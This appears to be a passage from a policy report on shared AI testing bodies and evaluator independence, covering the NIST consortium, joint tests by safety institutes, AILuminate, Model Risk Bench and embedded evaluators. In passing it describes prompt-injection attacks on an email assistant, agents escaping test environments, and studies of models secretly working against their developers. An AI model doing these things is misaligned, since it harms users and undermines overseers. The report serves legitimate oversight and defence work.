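The July 2026 rules in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* allow foreign organisations to apply but exclude individuals acting on their own behalf. Each member's CRADA must name everyone who works on the consortium's research, including people who help only briefly and those who never deal with NIST or the other members.

If the accountancy firm joined and its IT manager wanted a bookkeeper to label test results for an afternoon, the bookkeeper couldn't start until NIST had returned a signed amendment naming her. The rule lets NIST track who is working on shared material, but it discourages members from bringing in a specialist for a day, which red teams often need to do.

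The contract also controls publicity. It gives members a fixed statement about their participation and instructs them not to say anything else about the consortium in public. The statement includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and adds that NIST doesn't endorse any product. Members can repost NIST's own announcements, but they can't write on LinkedIn that they are excited to have joined. They must send NIST a draft of any opinion piece for clearance before publishing it. NIST promises "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the agreed wording, but doesn't specify what action.

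These restrictions stop companies from using a seat on a committee with government scientists to imply that their products are safe. But they also make it hard for a member to say publicly that a task group is achieving nothing or that one company dominates it. A narrower rule against using membership to promote a product would prevent the misleading advertising and leave members free to criticise.

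Some work may be open to only some members. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May notice, describes possible separate groups for national-security research, with extra security requirements. NIST alone would decide which members could take part.

### The task groups

NIST listed six task groups in July 2026. They produce drafts, templates and research. The last column gives possible ways for a red team to use the results.

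| Task group | What it works on | Possible use to a red team |
|---|---|---|
| Testing zero drafts | Early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | A common minimum to put in a contract with testers |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and effects, for use with NIST's ARIA programme | More consistent decisions about which replies are harmful |
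| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in the science of AI testing | Warning of where a method is weak |
| BENGAL | Misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in language models used for intelligence analysis | Ways to protect a system that reads unreliable or secret material |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | A report that others can compare with their own |
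| Chemical and biological security | New approaches to measuring risks in these fields | Help with tests that few organisations have the expertise to design |

A "zero draft" is a thorough first version of a standard that NIST gives to the private bodies that write and adopt standards, so that they don't have to start from scratch. They can change the draft or drop it. The BENGAL group works with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. None of the six groups works only on red teaming, although guidelines for it were among the original aims.

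NIST planned Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, after its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the intended participants as organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. They would discuss the difficulties of responding to incidents, and that summer's escapes from test environments had provided many examples.

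### What the NIST consortium has produced

The consortium's most concrete publication concerns the tools that agents use. In January 2025 about 140 experts attended a workshop on how to classify these tools, and NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* presented the results that August. NIST wanted a common vocabulary so that developers could tell customers what an agent could do and people reporting flaws could specify the kind of tool involved.

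The participating experts suggested seven ways to sort tools: by the action a tool makes possible, the harm that could follow and whether anyone could undo it, the tool's reliability, the form in which the agent uses it, how easily people can monitor it, what it has permission to change, and how much freedom the agent has in using it. They didn't settle on a single scheme, and some thought combining several would work better.

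NIST developed two of these ideas into tables. The first divides tools into those that let an agent perceive its surroundings, those that help it reason and those that let it act. At the accountancy firm, searching an inbox is perception and sending a file is action. The second table classifies agents both by whether they work only with trusted material and by whether they can only read, make limited changes or change things freely.

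| | Can only read | Can make limited changes | Can change things freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted surroundings | Answers questions from a fixed set of documents | Operates one application | Writes code in a trusted store of code |
| Untrusted surroundings | Researches a subject on the web | Uses a web browser | Operates a whole computer |

The office assistant reads email from strangers and can send files within limits, so it belongs beside the agent that uses a browser. A red team can see from that position that an outsider can put text in front of the assistant and that the assistant can do damage in response. If the firm removed the assistant's ability to send anything, the assistant would move one column to the left. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary but couldn't send out a tax file.

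One company could have drawn up both tables alone, but the workshop brought in a wider range of suggestions and made it more likely that competitors would use the same terms. NIST invited readers to adapt the tables, but it doesn't name any company that has adopted them or changed an agent because of them. The tables are best judged as a modest aid to threat modelling.

Members of Task Group 8 also gave feedback on the ten incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The members could offer a broader view of incidents than government staff could easily get from a single firm, since each developer affected by Irregular's faulty set-up knew only part of what had happened. But the public can't see what the members suggested or which suggestions the agencies accepted, so it's unclear whether companies that helped to write voluntary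 rules for themselves improved the rules, weakened them or did both.

NIST first promised that the consortium's work would be open and transparent, but two and a half years later it was offering the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. FedScoop complained in May 2026 that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing because NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or achievements. The complaint is largely fair, although NIST had published the workshop's lessons and an account of the first plenary meeting.

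The consortium researches methods and does not clear models for release. A company cannot submit a product to it for approval, and membership is not evidence that a company's models are safe. One of the task groups supports NIST's ARIA programme, which tests systems that companies submit, but under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, NIST will not use those tests for oversight or certification. CAISI tests individual models separately from the consortium.

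### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have formed a smaller group to compare how they test AI systems. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Delegates came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, among other places, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). NIST listed testing practices and common ways to interpret test results among the network's priorities. The members also announced more than $11 million for research on problems such as deepfakes and fraud, rather than for a shared testing laboratory.

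In a joint test, the institutes agree on a model and a set of tasks, run the tests in their own offices and compare the results. When the scores differ, they look for the reason. For example, one team may have allowed longer answers or used a compressed copy of the model that runs on cheaper computers. An institute testing alone might never notice that such a choice had affected its score.

The first exercise, a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's Llama 3.1. BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco* (2024) reports that members presented early findings in Paris in February 2025. The teams tested the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. They found that seemingly small differences in method could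 change the results for the same model.

In the second exercise, in early 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime, used an automated judge to assess the responses, and had people who spoke each language check its assessments. Safeguards were on average somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the automated assessments. A third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

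The language tests are the best example of work that the members could not easily have done alone. An institute in London can pay for a translation into Kiswahili, but it would have trouble judging whether a model's reply contained a threat that a Kenyan reader would recognise. Testing in different languages also matters in practice, as Llama's failures in Telugu and Gujarati at CAMLIS showed.

The exercises help the institutes' own testing more directly than they help developers improve their models. If Britain and Singapore know which settings change a score, they can agree on those settings before they test an unreleased model. The exercises were a poor way to fix a particular product, because the models were already public and nobody could recall the copies of Llama or Gemma that people had downloaded. Developers could use the findings when training later models, but an improvement in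 those models wouldn't prove that the joint test had caused it.

### MLCommons and the AILuminate benchmarks

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of more than 100 companies, universities and other organisations. It became known for MLPerf, a set of tests that compare how fast different computers train and run AI models. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, takes a similar approach to testing AI models for harmful answers. Rival companies agree on a test and let a neutral body hold the questions.

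The first full version of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark came out in December 2024. It has about 24,000 prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice. Half of the prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden so that developers can't train their models on them. Several AI models check whether each reply breaks a written set of rules.

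MLCommons then grades the system from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference system made from existing models. A system that breaks them about as often as the reference gets Good, and one that breaks them more than three times as often gets Poor. For example, if the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its replies, a system at 2.5% is Good and one at 7% is Poor. To be Excellent, a system has to break the rules in fewer than one reply in 1,000, regardless of the reference's rate.

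A buyer could easily misread these grades. A grade of "Good" means that a model behaves about as well as certain other models, and a 2% rate of harmful replies might still be far too high for the pharmacy's assistant. The grade is also based on replies to ordinary harmful requests, without attacks designed to get around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues adds such attacks, but only from a prepared set.

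Any large developer could afford to write 24,000 prompts, but its rivals would suspect it of choosing questions that its own model answered well. Competitors have to work together to set common rules and appoint a neutral keeper of the hidden prompts. This gives customers who can't run their own tests better evidence than each seller's own figures.

The benchmarks are less useful for showing that products have improved. A developer may train its model on the practice prompts, and a better grade could then mean that the model is safer or only that it has learned the style of the test. The hidden half only partly solves this problem, because it resembles the practice half. Comparing different editions of the jailbreak benchmark doesn't help either, for the reasons Maple and colleagues give. A developer could show improvement convincingly by describing a fault that the benchmark exposed and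 reporting results on new prompts before and after the repair.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and Model Risk Bench

NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. Two months later the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. On 1 December NVIDIA announced the alliance's main product so far, Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing security risks in AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA developed the tools with Microsoft and other alliance partners and released them on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

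A developer using the tools starts with a common list of risks, which NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote for companies that use AI. It tests its model against the list, trains the model further to address the weaknesses, and tests again to see whether they have shrunk. Partners such as Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and Reflection are contributing tests, training methods and ways to detect risks.

The third step makes this suite different from AILuminate, which grades a model and leaves the developer to fix it. It could be particularly useful to a firm that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers. Such a firm can retrain the model itself, but it may have no safety researchers and can't rely on filters run by the model's developer.

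Open-weight models need help resisting attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker run by Gray Swan, the company behind the hijacking contest. Within 15 prompt injection attacks, testers compromised NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NVIDIA's result was the worst of any model. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, so it is reassuring that its tracker ranked an NVIDIA model last.

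Model Risk Bench has a weakness, because the same list of risks guides both the training and the tests. A model trained against the list should do better on tests drawn from it, even if it remains open to attacks the list omits. The company Artificial Analysis has built the list into its Safety Index, which ranks open and closed models. The scores therefore come from an independent source, but NVIDIA and Microsoft still chose what counts as a risk, and both sell AI products. The index also includes legitimate requests, so a model can't rank highly by refusing everything.

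Pooling the work makes sense because a small developer would struggle to assemble the tests, the training methods and a public ranking by itself. The partners are less independent than they appear, since NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face. A launch announcement can't show that any product is safer. NVIDIA could provide good evidence fairly soon by applying the tools to Nemotron and having Gray Swan attack it again with methods that the training didn't cover.

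### The four compared

| | NIST consortium | International network | MLCommons | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 280 organisations by May 2026 | Government AI institutes and similar bodies | More than 100 companies, universities and others | NVIDIA, Microsoft and other AI and security companies |
| Legal form | A CRADA between NIST and each member | Voluntary cooperation between governments | Non-profit association | Industry coalition under the Linux Foundation |
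| Funding | NIST's budget, plus members' staff time, data and facilities | Each government pays for its own testing | Mainly membership fees | Partners contribute their own work to Model Risk Bench |
| What members share | Expertise, data, models and drafts | Test methods, translations and results | Prompts, rules and judges | Risk definitions, tests and training methods |
| Who may publish | NIST, with fixed wording for members' statements about the consortium | The participating institutes, in joint reports | MLCommons publishes the grades | Partners release tools openly, and Artificial Analysis publishes its own index |
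| Output so far | Tool classifications and feedback on incident practices | Three joint exercises, on general abilities, languages and agents | AILuminate and the jailbreak benchmark | Model Risk Bench |

The clearest case of a developer changing a product after a test came from outside these groups, when OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent. A consortium usually gives developers a document or a score, and each developer decides privately whether to act on it. A developer that does act has little reason to publicly credit a test that its competitors also use. Developers could show the effect of shared tests by stating in their system cards which test exposed a fault and what they changed.

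The accountancy firm can benefit without joining any of the four. It can use NIST's second table to see why an assistant that reads strangers' email needs more testing than one that reads only the firm's handbook. An AILuminate grade could help it reject a badly behaved model before spending money on testers. If its clients write in several languages, the joint exercises are a reason to repeat the outsider's attacks in each language and have someone who speaks it read the replies.

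## Designing a shared testing body: the choices and their costs

Several developers could go further than a consortium and set up a shared body that attacks all their models, including unreleased ones, and warns each member about attacks that worked on other members' models. The founders would have to decide who pays, who grants access, who may publish, how to protect the attacks and models, whether everyone uses the same tests, and who sets the standard and checks the results. Each decision limits the others. For example, a developer that shows testers more of its work usually wants more control over what they publish.

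### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay its own testers, which costs taxpayers nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. They are right, because a harsh report could cost Accenture business worth much more than the testing fee.

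Donations avoid that conflict. The non-profit METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget. But donors can lose interest, and few evaluators could raise as much.

Developers could also pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect a fee from developers, accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit. A developer would then neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. The proposal compares AI to products such as cars and medicines, and to company accounts, which accredited auditors check. Public companies choose and pay their own auditors, however, so the clearinghouse would be stricter. Its weakness is that the fee is optional, so a developer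 that disliked its auditor could stop taking part.

Taxpayers could pay for everything, as they do at CAISI. The testers would then be financially independent of developers but dependent on politicians.

### Who grants access and can withdraw it

Developers currently control testers' access to their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers know when a model is ready to test and suffer most if it leaks, but they can also shut out testers who find something embarrassing.

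On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it generally tries to share the design when the stakes justify it.

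OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for its four assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only. The scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed. |
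| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This access, which includes source code and training data, is much more than customers get but still falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and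 that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Even approved staff may be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, but the dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the reason for them.

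It is too early to judge what embedding has achieved. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports before it had staff embedded there, so the reviews alone don't show what the new access added. OpenAI's assessors had only just begun work when OpenAI announced the programme.

The alternative is an agency with a legal right to enter AI companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice, whereas six people can review only a fraction of what a leading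 AI developer produces. More fundamentally, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

### Who may publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports. The terms agreed in 2026 vary widely.

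| Arrangement | What the evaluators may publish | What they may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves | Not stated in the announced terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings, with narrowly defined redactions | It can publicly challenge them |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing |
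| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

The summer test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is the clearest case of evaluators accepting limits on public disclosure in return for access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent a researcher, who saw internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary that did not indicate what OpenAI had removed. That may have been a reasonable trade for a first attempt, since OpenAI could act on the full report. But the evaluators had not verified that OpenAI had fixed the production safeguards, so the public had to rely on the company's claim that it had.

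METR's later agreement with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can get deep access without giving up as much control over its report. The case for letting a developer approve a report is stronger when the evaluator is new. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, and a misunderstanding could mislead the public or reveal a trade secret. An approval right should therefore expire after the first report.

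A less obvious drawback of Apollo's terms is that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees may give Apollo a valuable lead, but the evidence for it may be in records Apollo can't read.

A shared body could avoid negotiating each report with each company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, and the pilot agreements gave none of them the right to approve it. A government partner can also be an obstacle to publication, as with the unpublished CAMLIS report.

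### How to protect pooled attacks and models

A central store of attacks lets testers try each new attack on every member's model the same day. Gray Swan's hijacking contest could show how attacks spread between models because the organisers held thousands of attacks in one place. But a store of attacks that still work would be valuable to criminals. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

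The safer option is to keep everything with the developer and have the testers work there. During the summer test, OpenAI's staff accompanied the visitors, whose company-issued devices never left the building. At METR, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

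These precautions protect secrets but remove much of the benefit of a shared body. A tester who knows only Anthropic's systems won't notice if OpenAI's have the same flaw. An escort may also discourage employees from speaking freely. One compromise is to let a few people run attacks across all the models while everyone else works with a single developer.

### Common or varied methods

Common tests let a reader compare models, and the joint exercises by government institutes showed that small differences in method can easily change a score. But if every tester uses the same method, they all share its faults. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI complained in July 2025 that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. If five developers had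 adopted one such test, their matching results would have seemed to confirm each other.

Testers can also share a blind spot because they use the same tools. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Teams that used the same agent would probably miss many of the same things.

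Varied methods make testers less likely to miss flaws. CAISI's mixed team, for example, reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI. The drawback is that nobody can use such a finding to rank ChatGPT Agent against a rival that faced different attacks. A shared body therefore needs a small set of common tests and a larger budget for testers to attack as they choose.

### Who sets the standard and who verifies

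Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models reach it. Giving both jobs to one agency is quick and keeps classified tests within a small group, but nobody outside it can notice a mistake.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding an independent assessor. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government under special contracts, to check the evaluations. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal names four candidates, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

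Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and base the criteria on what an organisation does. At present, a power company has no published standard for checking whether it qualifies.

The federation models the final decision on FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, but differs on who hires the assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that cloud providers hire their own assessors, which saves public money. The federation wants to avoid that kind of financial tie between assessors and the companies they assess.

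The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. These would shorten the preparation, but the testing would still take time. If the government used its full 30 days and the assessor then took another four weeks, the review would last 58 days. That is longer than the median gap between a leading developer's releases, which one tracker put at 49 days in 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30 day look at frontier AI* (2026). The assessor could work during the same 30 days, but then it and the government would have to share access to the model.

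Longer reviews would also meet resistance. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days for review. It quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the president, calling the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. Sacks also said the order was meant for large jumps in hacking ability, not every new version. If he is right, longer reviews would affect only a few models each year.

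A stronger objection is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres, so they would be independent of developers but not of the department whose work they were checking. Another is that the NSA would still help set the threshold and make the final decision. The proposal would therefore add a check to the existing process without fully separating the two roles.

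The centres wouldn't make the process public either. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. A second group with security clearance could catch technical errors, but outsiders still couldn't check the threshold. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is easier to support. It might give attackers some idea of who holds unreleased models, but they could probably guess that banks and power companies do.

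#### The outside auditor in the White House accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, developers set the standard and hire someone to verify that they meet it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document signed by the president and the leaders of six companies. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

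The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single method and leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards. This lets each company choose an auditor who suits its systems, and work can start before anyone agrees on a universal test. But a control can work as intended and still miss an attack its designers never considered, so this kind of audit needs a red team alongside it.

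Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, but the question is fair. As of 8 November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is plausible, because the accord calls for much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised.

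Aircraft certification, another of the federation's comparisons, is a poor match for the accord. An aircraft maker must meet a regulator's requirements before its planes can carry passengers, whereas a company that fails its audit under the accord can still release its model.

### What is left for government testing

A government testing body can do classified work that private evaluators can't easily do. Private evaluators' contracts may also stop them from comparing developers or telling the public what they found. These are part of the answer to critics who ask why such a body is still needed if companies hire auditors and let evaluators work in their offices.

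Government could also check the evaluators by accrediting them, assigning them to developers, and repeating a sample of their tests to see whether the results match. This would take fewer people than testing every model, which matters for an agency as small as CAISI. The federation's clearinghouse proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore give them a firm role in overseeing private auditors. But CAISI's recent move towards the White House suggests that the overseer would also need some protection from politicians.

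The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison shows what public testing can achieve, but AI systems are harder to test than cars. Competing cars can go through the same few crash tests, while an AI agent can fail at any of hundreds of steps and may change the following week. Anyone can also buy a car that is on sale, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so without a legal right to access, the government can't test the model if the developer refuses.

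### A design for five developers and one agency

Suppose the four fictional developers from the disclosure example, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, set up a testing centre with a fifth developer, Elm, and a government agency. All six sign up for two years. The centre tests only models that are a clear advance on the developer's previous one, and the members expect two of these per developer each year. Each test takes six people 20 working days, or 120 tester-days. Ten tests a year take 1,200 tester-days, enough work for about six full-time testers. Preparation, retests and reports might double that.

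| Decision | Term | Reason | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members pay both years' fees in advance, in proportion to their AI revenue. Taxpayers fund the classified tests. | Nobody can withhold money after a harsh report, and Cedar, the start-up, can afford to join. | One member supplies more than half the money, or threatens to leave after a bad result. |
| Access | Testers get the model with and without safeguards, its reasoning, and the right to approach any relevant employee. A developer can suspend access only for a security breach, for up to ten days, and the centre announces it. | A developer can protect its model but can't quietly end an awkward test. | Testers lose more than two of their 20 days waiting for accounts, or employees stop talking to them. |
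| Standard and verification | The agency sets the standard and publishes everything that isn't classified. The centre runs the tests, and the agency repeats one in ten. | The people who wrote the standard don't grade their own work. | The agency loosens the standard after a member fails, or its repeat tests often disagree with the centre's. |
| Publication | The centre publishes within 30 days of a model's release. Members can remove only working attacks, trade secrets and personal data. The report states how many cuts each made, and an outside referee settles disputes. | Neither a company nor the government can bury a finding. | Reports come out late, cuts increase, or the referee always sides with the same party. |
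| Security | Models stay on the developers' computers. Four named people can run an attack on all five models, and other testers work with one developer at a time. | The centre can find shared flaws without giving everyone access to everything. | A pooled attack turns up in real use before the fix, or a hired red team breaks into the store. |
| Methods | Of the 120 tester-days, 36 go to common tests, 60 to free attacks and 24 to a separate team that uses different tools. | Readers can compare models, and no single method decides the result. | Scores on the common tests improve while free attacks succeed as often as before, or both teams keep finding the same flaws. |

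Suppose a tester finds a new hidden-instruction attack on Birch's model on day 8. One of the four people with wider access tries it on the other developers' models and finds it also works on Cedar's and Dogwood's. The centre tells those three developers the same day, and tells Alder and Elm only that their models passed. It never shares one developer's release dates with another, because doing so could break competition law. As in the disclosure example, the centre leaves the working attack out of the public report.

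Testing under this design takes 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. That is more than half the median gap between a leading developer's releases, so members leave minor updates out of testing. A member might describe a major model as minor to avoid a test, so the agency reviews those decisions every three months. A series of "minor" updates that add up to a large jump in ability is another sign of failure.

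Members also keep the right to release a model that fails. Giving the agency a veto would make the centre more powerful, but under a voluntary agreement a developer could decline to join. The report instead lists any serious flaw still open on the release date and names the executive who accepted the risk. If developers repeatedly release models with the same open flaws, publicity isn't enough, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to make the testing compulsory.
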